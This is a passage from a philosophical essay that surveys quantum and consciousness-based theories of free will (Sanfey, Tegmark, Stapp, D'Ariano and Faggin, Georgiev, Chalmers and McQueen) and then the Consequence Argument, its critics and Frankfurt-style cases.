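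4. A system without conscious presence could not have these alternatives.
5. Ideas affect behaviour, if only because they make people pause for thought.
6. So being conscious is enough to affect behaviour, whatever a person is conscious of.

Sanfey supports step 4 by imagining an artificial intelligence that perceives as well as a human and always tells the truth, but has no conscious experience. It can observe only from within its own perceptual and cognitive systems. Since these systems might be producing everything it perceives, it can never rule out that it is causing its own world.

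Sanfey thinks that a person's interpretation of her experience changes what she does later, through bodily movements that obey physical laws. He does not claim that the mind pushes matter around. When Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, for example, the planets moved as before, but physicists made different decisions. He also thinks that the choice between realism and idealism counts against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a physical structure.

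The comparison with the artificial intelligence is not quite fair. By Sanfey's own account, a person cannot rule out that her unconscious mind is producing what she perceives, and knows only that she is not producing it consciously. The machine could likewise report that its planning system did not produce an image, without ruling out that some other part of it did. Sanfey could answer that the machine's records may be wrong, whereas a person cannot be wrong about what she is consciously doing. This would make the person's report more certain than the machine's, but it would not give her a hypothesis that the machine lacks. An unconscious program could store both realism and idealism and spend time comparing them.

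Step 2 is doubtful as well. Sanfey says the conscious present lasts around 100 milliseconds, which is long enough for signals to pass between neurons several times. The observer and the observed may seem simultaneous to a person even if they correspond to successive stages of activity in the person's brain, one causing the next.

Even if every step were sound, the argument would not show that the observer's choice is free in the libertarian sense. Suppose a philosophy student in a deterministic world wonders whether matter exists. Both answers fit everything she experiences, and thinking about them keeps her awake. But the past and the laws of nature have already settled that she will become a realist. Sanfey's premises could all be true of her. He says that consciousness creates "additional degrees of causal freedom", but his argument supports only additional uncertainty about what the world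 is like. It is also odd to call settling on realism or idealism a choice, since few people can adopt idealism at will.

At best, the argument shows that consciousness affects behaviour, which a compatibilist can accept. Even this is uncertain, because the brain activity that accompanies the student's thoughts might have kept her awake without any experience. Sanfey also predicts that when a person is conscious, the electromagnetic fields of microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, will match the fields that the neurons create when they fire in synchrony. Experimenters could test this, but a match would not show whether the person is free.

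### Tegmark's autonomy requirement

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2014) looks for the physical properties that distinguish conscious matter from solids, liquids and gases. He assumes there is no soul or other non-physical ingredient. If a soul did push particles around, he says, physicists could treat it as one more physical entity and study the laws it obeys.

Tegmark proposes that a conscious system must store a lot of information, process it, and form an integrated whole. It must also be substantially independent of its surroundings, so that forces inside it largely determine how it changes. He uses the term *autonomy* for the combination of information processing (which he also calls dynamics) and independence.

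Independence is not enough by itself. Tegmark found that if one divides a quantum world into parts that are as independent as possible, nothing in any of them ever changes. He calls this the quantum Zeno paradox. A conscious system needs to change in complex ways while remaining fairly independent, so he measures autonomy with a ratio:

*A* = *τ*ind / *τ*dyn.

Here *τ*dyn is roughly the time the system needs for one elementary step of information processing, and *τ*ind is roughly the time it takes to exchange a significant amount of information with its surroundings. If a step takes a millisecond and a significant exchange takes a second, the autonomy is 1,000.

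High autonomy is easy to achieve. In one of Tegmark's models, the autonomy of a system of *b* quantum bits grows in proportion to 2³ᵇ for large *b*, so each extra bit multiplies it by eight. This holds even if the system interacts strongly with its surroundings. The surroundings constantly pick up information about the system's position, much as light does when it bounces off a moving ball, but they hardly disturb its motion. Tegmark notes that clocks and diesel generators are also highly autonomous, but in his view they are not conscious, because autonomy is only one of the necessary conditions and they can store very little information.

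All of this is compatible with determinism. Tegmark assumes that the quantum state of the world always follows the Schrödinger equation, as in the many-worlds theory, so results only seem random to the observer. He treats this apparent randomness and outside interference as obstacles to predicting a system's future from its present state, and he looks for ways to minimise both. Libertarians want a person's present state to leave some of her choices open. A highly autonomous system is closer to the compatibilist's idea of an agent, because what it does next depends mainly on its present state.

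Tegmark offers autonomy as a condition for consciousness, not as an account of free will, and Pereboom's stories about Professor Plum show how much autonomy and free will can differ. The last-minute interference in Case 1 makes Plum less autonomous, since his decision depends partly on something outside him at the time. But in Case 2 he was programmed long before he decides, so his brain may be just as autonomous at that moment as it is in Case 4, where he had a normal upbringing. A system can be largely independent of its present surroundings even if people or events in the distant past determined everything about it.

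## Quantum theories of mind that give the observer a free choice

An experimenter who measures an electron asks a question, such as whether it is on the left, and gets an answer. Textbook quantum mechanics does not determine which question the experimenter asks or which answer results, and some theories of mind locate free will in one of these two places.

The physicist Henry Stapp applied Bohr's idea of a freely chosen question to the brain. He thinks people constantly ask such questions about their own brain activity. Others identify free will with the answer rather than the choice of question.

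### Von Neumann's two processes

Stapp starts from the work of John von Neumann, who in the 1930s distinguished two ways a quantum state changes. Process 1 is the abrupt change that occurs in a measurement. Process 2 is the smooth, deterministic change that follows the Schrödinger equation. Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard explain in *Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology* that von Neumann needed both because, if Process 2 had been the only process since the Big Bang, the Moon's quantum state would now be smeared across a large part of the sky.

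Stapp uses the name Process 1 only for the effect of the question, and treats the answer as a separate step. If a matrix *S* represents the state of the system, the question changes it as follows:

*S* → *S*′ = *PSP* + (*I* − *P*)*S*(*I* − *P*).

Here *P* is an operation that keeps only the part of the state that matches the answer "yes", and *I* − *P* keeps only the part that matches "no". For an electron with amplitudes of 0.6 for "left" and 0.8 for "right", the matrix has the Born-rule probabilities, 0.36 and 0.64, on the diagonal and 0.48 in the other two places. These off-diagonal numbers allow left and right to interfere. When someone asks whether the electron is on the left, Process 1 sets both to zero, so the question changes the state before there is an answer. The answer then comes at random, a step Stapp calls nature's choice.

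The effect depends on which question the experimenter asks. Stapp (2008), in *Physicalism Versus Quantum Mechanics*, gives the example of an electron whose spin points along a certain axis. If she asks whether it points that way, the answer will certainly be yes. If she asks about an axis at right angles, yes and no are equally likely, and afterwards the spin points one way or the other along the new axis. She chooses which pair of results is possible, but not which of the two occurs.

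Von Neumann also showed that the predictions are the same wherever one draws the line between the observer and what she observes. The measuring instrument, her eyes and even her whole brain can be on either side. If her brain is on the observed side, only what von Neumann called the "abstract ego" is left to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) describes von Neumann as fairly cautious about the role of consciousness. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer argued in 1939 that consciousness completes a measurement, and Eugene Wigner later suggested that it changes the physical state of the measured system. Stapp develops this tradition by drawing the line at the brain, so that a person's questions act directly on her own brain.

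### How effort could hold a plan in place

A woman who is afraid of spiders might try to keep her hand still while one walks over it. As signals arrive at her nerve endings, calcium ions enter through channels that are less than a nanometre wide at their narrowest point. Because of the uncertainty principle, squeezing an ion into such a small space makes its sideways speed uncertain, so its quantum state spreads out as it moves on. The ion may or may not reach a site where it would help release a chemical messenger, and the state of the brain then includes both possibilities. This happens at trillions of nerve endings. According to Schwartz and colleagues, Process 2 therefore produces a mass of overlapping plans, some for keeping her hand still and others for pulling it away.

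Process 1 selects one of these plans. Physically, the plan is what Stapp calls a *template for action*, a pattern of brain activity that tends to produce the action if it lasts long enough. The woman has learned by trial and error which intentions go with which templates. When she intends to keep still, she is in effect asking whether her brain is in the matching state. If the answer is yes, that template becomes actual. But Process 2 continues, and her fear may soon replace the template with another. With effort, she can repeat the question in quick succession, which holds the template in place.

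Stapp deliberately gives effort a very small role. Many Process 1 events are passive, and the brain controls them automatically. Effort only increases how often the questions are asked, a rate he calls *attention density*.

The theory relies on the quantum Zeno effect, which takes its name from the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea and became well known through a 1977 paper by the physicists Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan. Take a system that starts in state A and would change completely into state B in one second if nobody measured it. Its amplitude for A is the cosine of an angle that grows steadily from 0 to 90 degrees, or π/2. Now suppose someone asks *N* times, at equal intervals, whether the system is still in A. The angle grows by only π/2*N* before each question, and every yes resets it to zero. The probability of getting yes every time is

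*p* = [cos²(π/2*N*)]ᴺ.

| Number of questions, *N* | Probability of yes each time | Probability of yes every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.98 |

The effect occurs because the chance of leaving A during a short interval is proportional to the square of the interval's length. With ten times as many questions, each interval is a tenth as long and the chance of leaving during it is about a hundredth as large, so the total chance falls to about a tenth. If the chance were proportional to the interval's length, asking more often would make no difference.

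Stapp derives the same result for brain states under a limited disturbance. In his 2008 model, the template is an electromagnetic oscillation synchronized across separate regions of the brain. The questions change with the oscillation, so the repeated answers keep the brain following it rather than freezing it at one point. He argues that these oscillations have so much energy that neither heat nor decoherence would disrupt the effect.

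This would give the woman more control than a single random event could. Each answer obeys the Born rule, but after a first yes, she can make a long run of yeses almost certain by asking fast enough. In the two-state example, however, rapid questions hold the system in B just as firmly as in A. If the first answer is no, asking quickly would tend to keep her brain away from the template she wants. She would have to ask more slowly until she got a yes, and only then speed up.

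Schwartz and colleagues find support for their theory in psychology. William James wrote in 1892 that "effort of attention" is the essential phenomenon of will, and that it keeps a thought in mind that would otherwise slip away. Later experiments showed that people can perceive several things at once but tend to select their actions one at a time. In one, an adult's mental age on an intelligence test fell to eight when they also had to respond with a foot to a rapid series of tones. Schwartz and colleagues explain this bottleneck by proposing that Process 1 events form a single sequence. But a classical machine with one central processor would have a bottleneck too, and they admit that some classical model could perhaps explain the findings.

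They also discuss a 2002 experiment in which people looked at disturbing pictures. When the subjects only attended to their feelings, the pictures activated limbic areas, which are involved in emotion. When the subjects reinterpreted the pictures to make them less upsetting, prefrontal areas became active instead. In Stapp's theory, the subjects' effort held in place the template for reinterpreting. The experiment shows that following an instruction changes brain activity, but someone who thinks the brain is a classical machine would also expect that.

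Schwartz and colleagues reply that nobody could teach this skill without words such as "effort" and "feeling", because people can't follow an instruction to modulate their prefrontal cortex. This is true, but it shows little about physics. A computer teacher tells her students to delete a paragraph rather than to switch certain transistors, even though the transistors carry out the whole operation.

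### What fixes the question

Nothing in Stapp's theory determines which question a person asks, or when. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, consider this a hard problem for his approach. They point out that he has to add a separate process in the observer's mind, "asking a question of nature", which he treats as basic and does not explain.

Stapp sees the gap as an advantage because it leaves room for conscious choices to affect the brain. He says the physical aspects of the theory do not determine the question "even statistically". This goes further than saying the question is random, and it violates even the version of causal closure that allows for chance, since no physical cause sets the odds. Schwartz and colleagues accept that a person's intentions are "surely related in some way to his historical past", and that a complete theory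 would have to say more. But they do not explain where the will comes from. They treat choices as inputs to the theory, just as a physicist calculating an electron's path takes the magnet's setting as given.

This may be enough for a psychologist, who can ask people to make an effort and then measure what happens, but it is not enough for a theory of free will. If undiscovered psychological laws connect the woman's past to the questions she asks, her choice might be determined, and only a compatibilist could call it free. If nothing fixes her questions, they resemble Ginet's uncaused volitions, and it is hard to see what makes them hers. The theory therefore better supports the claim that effort makes a difference than the claim that how much effort she makes is up to her.

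The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody has worked out precisely how superpositions and collapses would occur in the brain activity that accompanies conscious events. For years Stapp insisted that he was using orthodox quantum mechanics. He did leave its equations unchanged, but most physicists would not consider it orthodox to include the observer's mental state. In 2015 he went further and proposed that the mind influences nature's answers as well as the observer's questions. In this version, the answers are not really random, because the values in observers' minds bias them towards some results.

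### Free will as the unpredictable answer

*Hard Problem and Free Will* (D'Ariano and Faggin, 2020) places the choice entirely in the answer. Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano is a physicist, and Federico Faggin is best known for designing early microprocessors. They hold a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of everything in nature. In their version, it is a basic feature of information, and physics depends on information.

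D'Ariano and Faggin argue that this information is quantum because experience is private. Nobody can share another person's experience, and they assume that this is true in principle, not just because of technical limits. People can in principle pass on classical information, such as the text of a letter, without disturbing the original, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or read it completely without disturbing it. They conclude that experience must consist of quantum information, or of something stranger that is also impossible to copy.

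They then argue that each experience corresponds to a *pure* quantum state, one that involves no uncertainty about which state the system is in. They compare this to a coin under someone's hand. The coin is heads up, but an onlooker can say only that heads and tails each have a probability of one half. These probabilities describe the onlooker's knowledge, not the coin. Similarly, a person always has one definite experience, even if it is of a blurred coin, and only other people have to describe that experience with probabilities.

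For the state to remain pure, exactly one of several possible operations must occur at each step. If *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on up to *O*ₜ are the operations that occur, and *ω*₀ is the initial state, then the state after *t* steps is

|*ω*ₜ⟩ = *O*ₜ … *O*₂*O*₁|*ω*₀⟩.

The square of this vector's length is the probability of the whole sequence. The senses and memory affect which operations are possible but do not determine which one occurs. D'Ariano and Faggin identify the outcome of each step with the person's free will. An observer who does not know the outcomes has to add up all the possible operations and gets a mixture, like the onlooker with the coin.

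They define a will as free if outside observers can't predict it for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. They say the outcome is random for everyone except the conscious system itself, which knows it precisely. But knowing a result is different from choosing it. Someone who covers a tossed coin with her hand can peek and learn more than an onlooker, but she still had no say in how it landed.

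The definition also makes free will depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, quantum probabilities reflect a lack of knowledge, so nobody's will would be free in this sense. D'Ariano and Faggin reply that experiments have violated the CHSH inequality, but the de Broglie–Bohm theory is compatible with those violations. They also call explanations that rely on faster-than-light influence artificial, but this does not refute those explanations.

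### Free will in bits

Danko Georgiev, who works on quantum theories of the brain, also identifies free choice with the answer, and he tries to measure how much of it a person has. Georgiev (2021), in *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will*, describes the brain as having *propensities*, which are real physical tendencies towards several possible outcomes. A choice makes one of these outcomes actual. If the outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the amount of free will in bits is

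*F* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

This is the formula for Shannon entropy, which measures how much an observer can expect to learn from the result. Someone who is equally likely to choose vanilla or chocolate ice cream exercises 1 bit of free will. If the probabilities are 75 and 25 percent, she exercises about 0.8 bits, and if she is certain to choose vanilla, she exercises none. If she makes an unbiased choice between the flavors and another between a cone and a cup, the total is 2 bits, whether she makes the two choices separately or picks one of the four combinations.

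Georgiev applies this to synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. He says that synapses in the pathways connecting the senses and muscles to the brain release their chemical messengers reliably and have no free will. In the cortex, a nerve impulse triggers a release with a probability of only about 0.35, which gives 0.934 bits of free will per synapse. He multiplies this by 7,500 synapses per cell, more than 11 billion cells and 9.6 impulses per second to get over 96 terabytes of free will per second.

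The calculation assumes that each of these releases is a matter of quantum chance, but even if that is right, the formula measures unpredictability, not control. By this measure, someone who is certain to rescue a drowning child exercises no free will in doing so, while Austin's nervous twitch would contain a full bit of free will if it were as likely to happen as not. Georgiev suggests that evolution favoured free will because a gazelle that swerves unpredictably can escape from a circle of lions, but the swerve would confuse the lions just as much if the gazelle had no control over it.

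Another problem is that nobody is aware of choosing what trillions of synapses do. Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, answers that the conscious mind is identical to the quantum state of the brain. In his account, the brain that a neuroscientist observes is the outcome the mind has chosen, seen from outside. A woman who decides to move her hand goes from wanting to move it to experiencing the movement, and doesn't need to know which neurons are firing. The identity also explains why she can't choose what happens in someone else's brain.

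Georgiev imagines that Alice and Bob each choose between 0 and 1 a hundred times, without bias. Alice's digits look random to Bob, and his look random to her, but each experiences their own digits as choices. He concludes that randomness is how free will appears to an outside observer.

Georgiev's equations do not show this. He says that the mathematics of random processes leaves out the agent who makes the choices. To show that the agent may be outside the system, he points out that chess pieces also seem to move unpredictably if a description leaves out the players. But the same equations would describe a brain in which events happen without anyone choosing them. Georgiev excludes this possibility by counting a random quantum event in the brain as a genuine choice by the brain, which is the point in dispute. He also thinks that all quantum states consist of experiences, so his argument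 would give an electron a little free will, as Conway and Kochen do.

### Consciousness as a trigger

Consciousness could also affect the physical world without choosing either the question or the answer. Chalmers and McQueen explore, but do not endorse, a theory in which consciousness makes the quantum state collapse but the Born rule alone governs the result. Suppose an electron is in a superposition (a quantum combination) of left and right. A detector that interacts with it enters the superposition too, and so do the eyes of a woman who looks at the detector. If the superposition reached the brain activity that accompanies consciousness, she would be in a superposition of seeing "left" and seeing "right". In this theory, consciousness resists such superpositions, so the electron, the detector and her brain all collapse to one result. The collapse always selects between states of consciousness,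 so the theory does not need Stapp's separate process for choosing a question.

The simplest version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, which Stapp also relies on. If consciousness could never be in a superposition, it would behave as if someone were measuring it continuously. In the Zeno formula, *N* would grow without limit and the probability of staying in the same state would approach 1. Nobody asleep could wake up, and consciousness could never have emerged in a universe that began without it.

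Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of conscious states but make them unstable. They formalize this idea by combining integrated information theory with the physicist Philip Pearle's model of gradual collapse. Because integrated information theory attributes some consciousness even to very simple systems, quantum computers may be able to test the combined theory. Experimenters could take two units that keep swapping their states, prepare them in a superposition that the theory links to two different experiences, and look for interference. Finding it would rule out the version with rapid collapse.

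In this theory, consciousness affects behaviour. A man's brain might be in a superposition of choosing to raise his left hand and choosing to raise his right. The two choices feel different to him, so the superposition collapses and one hand goes up. But the Born rule sets the probability that each hand rises, and his consciousness does not change it. The probabilities would be the same if an unconscious physical property triggered the collapse in the same circumstances. Chalmers and McQueen largely accept the objection that this gives consciousness only "a sort of dice-rolling role", though they doubt that consciousness needs a stronger one. They leave the question of free will aside.

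Chalmers and McQueen also mention a way to give consciousness more control, similar to Stapp's 2015 proposal. The experience of acting might bias the collapse, making intelligent choices more likely than the Born rule predicts. They do not find this attractive, because it would sacrifice the simplicity of quantum mechanics, and they note that experiments could perhaps refute it.

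## Whether a determined agent could have done otherwise

People who look for free will in quantum events usually assume that an agent in a deterministic world could never have done anything else. The best-known attempt to prove this is the Consequence Argument. Carl Ginet published an early version in 1966, and Peter van Inwagen developed the argument in the 1970s and in his book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). According to the argument, if determinism is true, whatever we do is a consequence of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So their consequences, including our own actions, are not up to us either.

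### The argument line by line

Van Inwagen's most widely discussed version uses a symbol for having no choice. N*p* means that *p* is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. The box □ stands for logical necessity, so □*p* means that *p* could not have been false under any circumstances. The argument needs two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

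Alpha is hard to dispute. *The State of the Free Will Debate* (Nahmias, 2006) gives the example that nothing weighs more than itself, a necessary truth that nobody can do anything about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea behind Beta with a poker game. Diamond Jim holds two pairs and has no power over the fact that Calamity Sam draws a straight flush, or over the fact that a straight flush beats two pairs. It seems to follow that he has no power over the fact that Sam's hand beats his.

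Suppose that Ruth takes tea at breakfast in a deterministic world. Let *P* be a complete description of the world at some moment before humans existed, let *L* be all the laws of nature, and let *Q* be the truth that Ruth takes tea.

1. □((*P* & *L*) → *Q*). This is what determinism implies.
2. □(*P* → (*L* → *Q*)). From 1, by logic.
3. N(*P* → (*L* → *Q*)). From 2, by Alpha.
4. N*P*. Premise: the past is fixed.
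5. N(*L* → *Q*). From 3 and 4, by Beta.
6. N*L*. Premise: the laws are fixed.
7. N*Q*. From 5 and 6, by Beta.

So nobody, including Ruth, had a choice about whether she took tea. *Q* could be any truth about what anyone does, so nobody in a deterministic world ever has a choice about anything.

Line 1 follows from the definition of determinism, and line 2 restates line 1. A compatibilist who accepts Alpha but not the conclusion must therefore reject Beta, line 4, or line 6.

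Van Inwagen's argument doesn't mention causes. He called causation "a morass in which I for one refuse to set foot", and staying out of it also let him avoid one kind of reply. The philosopher Scott Sehon argues that we explain actions by their goals, not their causes. If Jane goes to a café to meet her friend, her purpose explains the trip, and Sehon infers that a thesis about causes cannot threaten her freedom. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) answers that the distant past and the laws of nature would still entail that Jane goes to the café, whatever best explains why she goes.

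### The untossed coin

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid as van Inwagen had stated it. Suppose a coin lies on a table all day. Ruth could have tossed it, but nobody did, and nobody can control how a tossed coin lands. Nobody had a choice about the fact that the coin did not land heads, because nobody could have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. But Ruth did have a choice about whether it landed on neither side, since tossing it would have made it land on one of them.

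Let *h* be "the coin did not land heads" and *t* be "the coin did not land tails". Then N*h* and N*t* are true and N(*h* & *t*) is false. Yet van Inwagen's rules allow us to derive it:

- □(*h* → (*t* → (*h* & *t*))) is a truth of logic, so Alpha gives N(*h* → (*t* → (*h* & *t*))).
- From this and N*h*, Beta gives N(*t* → (*h* & *t*)).
- From this and N*t*, Beta gives N(*h* & *t*).

The rules lead from truths to a falsehood, and Beta is the obvious culprit.

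Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. N*p* now means roughly that *p* is true and nobody was ever able to do anything that might have made it false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because Ruth was able to toss it and it might have landed heads, so N*h* is false. Beta is also valid on this reading. For *q* to be false, either *p* or *p* → *q* would have to be false, so if nothing anyone could do might have made either of them false, nothing anyone could do might have made *q* false.

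Ted Warfield changed the rule instead. His version, which Nahmias calls Beta-box, lets us infer N*q* only from N*p* and □(*p* → *q*). The coin is not a counterexample to this rule, because a coin that fails to land tails does not necessarily fail to land heads. The argument then needs only three lines, but its premise must be that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together. Warfield cannot derive this from the separate claims that nobody has a choice about the past and that nobody has a choice about the laws, since the coin shows that such inferences can fail.

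Michael Slote objects to Beta for a different reason. He thinks we call a fact unavoidable for someone when it has nothing to do with that person's agency, as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon has nothing to do with Ruth's. The laws and the remote past are unavoidable for Ruth in this sense, but her taking tea is not, because it came about through her deliberation. An incompatibilist will reply that this makes no difference if her deliberation was a consequence of facts that had nothing to do with her.

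### A different past or a different law

Whether line 4 is plausible depends on what *P* includes. Nahmias points out that if *P* included every truth about later times, such as that Ruth would have tea on Monday, a parallel argument would prove that nobody has a choice about anything, even if determinism were false. Few people would accept that conclusion, since what was true in the past about Monday's breakfast depends on what Ruth does on Monday. *P* must therefore describe only what the world was like in itself at the earlier time.

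Some compatibilists, including John Perry and Cian Dorr, reject the fixity of the past even then. They agree that Ruth cannot change the past, but they think she was able to take coffee, and that if she had, the past would have been slightly different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to someone's remark that she would be much richer if she were now dancing on the French Riviera. Dancing there would not make her rich, but she would have needed the money to get there. An incompatibilist can also use the comparison, because someone who can't afford the fare is not able to dance on the Riviera tonight, and she is unable to because she would have needed a different past.

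David Lewis drew a similar distinction about laws in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). Suppose the past and the laws determine that a man leaves his hand on his desk. If he had raised it after the same remote past, some actual law would have been false. Lewis distinguishes two abilities the man might have:

- **Strong:** he is able to break a law, by doing something that would itself violate a law or cause a violation.
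- **Weak:** he is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would have been broken.

Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have the strong ability, and Lewis agrees that nobody has it. The man at the desk needs only the weak one. If he had raised his hand, the violation would have been a small event shortly beforehand, perhaps a few neurons firing differently. His hand would have moved after that event, so the movement would not have caused it. Lewis thinks the Consequence Argument seems convincing because the strong ability is absurd, but that the argument works only if people also lack the weak one. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that Lewis also has to let the past vary a little, since the violation comes before the act.

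Van Inwagen's repair of Beta makes Lewis's point more pressing. On the new reading, N*L* is false if anyone was ever able to do something that would have required a different law, and Lewis thinks people can do such things.

Incompatibilists answer that Lewis has described what would have been true if Ruth had taken coffee, but hasn't shown that she was able to take it. A small miracle would have had to happen first, and she could not have brought it about. Similarly, a prisoner would have left her cell if the lock had fallen apart, and her leaving would not have caused that, but she was still unable to leave. Lewis can reply that the lock would hold even if the prisoner tried to leave, whereas nothing would have stopped Ruth if she had tried to take coffee. But this difference supports the claim that Ruth was able to take it only if ability depends on what happens when people try. So Lewis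 shows that a compatibilist need not believe in magical powers, but he still needs an account of ability.

### What it takes to be able

On the conditional analysis, Ruth could have taken coffee if she would have done so had she chosen to. This analysis fails for people who are incapable of making the choice. It also fails for a case in Schlosser's *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, in which a skilled golfer misses an easy putt. She could have holed it, but it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, because she did try and missed. The analysis also leads to a regress. If Ruth's ability to take coffee depends on what would happen if she chose it, we can ask whether she was able to choose it, and by the same analysis that depends on what would happen if she chose to choose it.

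Schlosser drops the claim that the conditional is necessary for ability and holds only that it can be sufficient when the agent has the right general skills. He stops the regress by treating choice separately. Ruth's action depends on her intention, and she was able to choose otherwise if, given different reasons, she would have formed a different intention. An incompatibilist will ask whether she could have had different reasons, or could have chosen coffee for the reasons she had.

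Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, like Turyn, compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. They ask what a person would do in various circumstances if the features underlying her ability were held fixed and worked normally. This deals with psychological incapacity, which is one of the features held fixed. It also allows people in a deterministic world to have abilities they never use. But Randolph Clarke objects that free will requires more than having such an ability. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, yet it is not up to the cube whether it dissolves. A pianist who freezes at an audition may still have the general ability to play the sonata, though in a clear sense she can't play it then.

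### Two descriptions of one breakfast

Christian List, in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2014), rejects both kinds of analysis. He thinks free will requires that doing otherwise really be possible, but that "possible" means different things in psychology and physics. A physical state specifies everything down to the last particle. An agent's state includes only what a theory of human behaviour would mention, such as her beliefs, desires and visible surroundings. It supervenes on the physical state, but many different physical states can realise it.

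Suppose that at eight o'clock Ruth is thirsty, has a pot of tea and a pot of coffee in front of her, and has not decided which to drink. Two physical states, *a* and *b*, could each realise this state, and they differ only in the positions of some molecules. Under the laws of physics, *a* leads to *a*′, in which she takes tea, and *b* leads to *b*′, in which she takes coffee.

| | Physical state at 8:00 | Ruth's state at 8:00 | Physical state at 8:01 | Ruth's state at 8:01 |
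|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | *a* | Undecided | *a*′ | Takes tea |
| History 2 | *b* | Undecided | *b*′ | Takes coffee |

List counts something as possible at a given time if it happens in at least one history that matches the actual one up to that time. Suppose history 1 is the actual one. In physical terms, history 2 does not match it at 8:00, so tea is the only possible outcome. In psychological terms, the two histories match at 8:00 and, we assume, before then, but diverge afterwards, so both tea and coffee are possible for Ruth. List calls this *agential* possibility. Neither physical history branches, so determinism holds in physics even though Ruth's future is open at the psychological level.

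The mathematics is sound, but it has little to do with minds. A weather map also leaves out most physical details and is compatible with the weather developing in several ways. List therefore has to show that the agent's state is the right thing to hold fixed when we ask what she can do.

One of his arguments concerns the word "can". According to the linguist Angelika Kratzer, it always means "can in view of" something, even if the speaker doesn't say what. A traveller can fly to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. Kratzer imagines a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a philosopher who answers that he could not, given the whole situation. She thinks the philosopher has misunderstood, because the judge had only certain aspects of the situation in mind. List takes those aspects to be the murderer's capacities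 as an agent. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks philosophers still underrate this kind of defence, partly because they confuse it with the conditional analysis.

The main objection is that the actual physical state still settles what Ruth does. As *No Easy Compatibilism* argues, *b* might have realised her psychological state, but in fact *a* did, and *a* leads to tea. Someone who knew only her psychology could not have predicted this, but that is a limit on what they knew. Suppose a video game seems to offer a player two endings, but the code now running can lead to only one of them. Different code would have produced the same screen and led to the other ending. A player who discovered this would be right to conclude that she had no real alternative.

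List (2019), in *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, replies that such objections make a category mistake by mixing a physical description of the world with a description of agents. On his view, abilities belong to the agential level, and physics has no concept of an option. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, adds that asking whether the world is deterministic makes sense only if we specify a level of description. But the two levels are not as separate as this reply requires. *No Easy Compatibilism* points out that if pressing a button puts an electron into a particle collider, the person at the button may well have a choice about whether the electron is there.

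Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, rebuilds van Inwagen's argument for List's two levels. He adds a third item to the past and the laws, the mapping that fixes which agential state each physical state realises. Together these entail that Ruth takes tea. If she has no choice about any of them, it follows by three uses of Beta that she has no choice about the tea. Birch assumes that a history is open to an agent only if it is also physically possible, and he admits that a compatibilist can reject this. But List's definition of agential possibility depends on the opposite assumption, that only the past as described at the agential level limits what an agent can do. Birch concludes that List's model represents compatibilism but gives no independent reason to believe it. This seems right, and it leaves List's case dependent on his arguments about language and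 the human sciences.

Other critics try to derive the incompatibilist conclusion from List's own assumptions. *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (Gebharter 2019) does so with a simple probabilistic model. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an imaginary "atomic slit case" to argue that physical details affect what is possible for an agent.

Suppose that in state *a*, but not in *b*, a tiny clot is about to block the blood supply to a part of Ruth's brain that she would need to reach for the coffee. Most people would say she could not have taken the coffee in *a*, even though no psychologist would have noticed anything wrong. List could reply that a good description of her as an agent should include the clot, because it damages her capacities, but can omit ordinary differences between *a* and *b*, which do not. An incompatibilist thinks these ordinary differences matter just as much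 as the clot, because they determine the outcome just as fully.

List accepts that it would refute his view if psychologists found deterministic laws that predicted every choice from a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances, because the agential level would then have no open futures either. His view also faces the libertarians' problem of luck, since the same state of mind could lead to theft or to honesty, depending on a few molecules.

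### Responsibility without alternatives

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacks the main reason for caring about this dispute, the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In a version of his example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black also wants Jones to shoot Smith, but would prefer not to interfere. He has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones if Jones shows any sign of changing his mind. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Because of Black's plan, Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without it.

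Nahmias applies this to the Consequence Argument. Black's arrangements guarantee the shooting, and Jones has no choice about them, so by Warfield's rule he has no choice about whether he shoots Smith. If he is responsible anyway, N does not express the kind of choice that responsibility requires, although van Inwagen defined it to do so. An incompatibilist might answer that Jones did have a choice about whether he shot Smith *on his own*, since he could have wavered and made Black step in. John Martin Fischer calls such leftover alternatives "flickers of freedom". He doubts that they could make Jones responsible, because wavering would only have put Jones under Black's control.

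Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed a more serious objection, the dilemma defence. Black has to know in time to interfere whether Jones will decide to shoot, so he needs an earlier sign. Suppose Jones blushes shortly before he decides to shoot, and Black will interfere only if he sees no blush.

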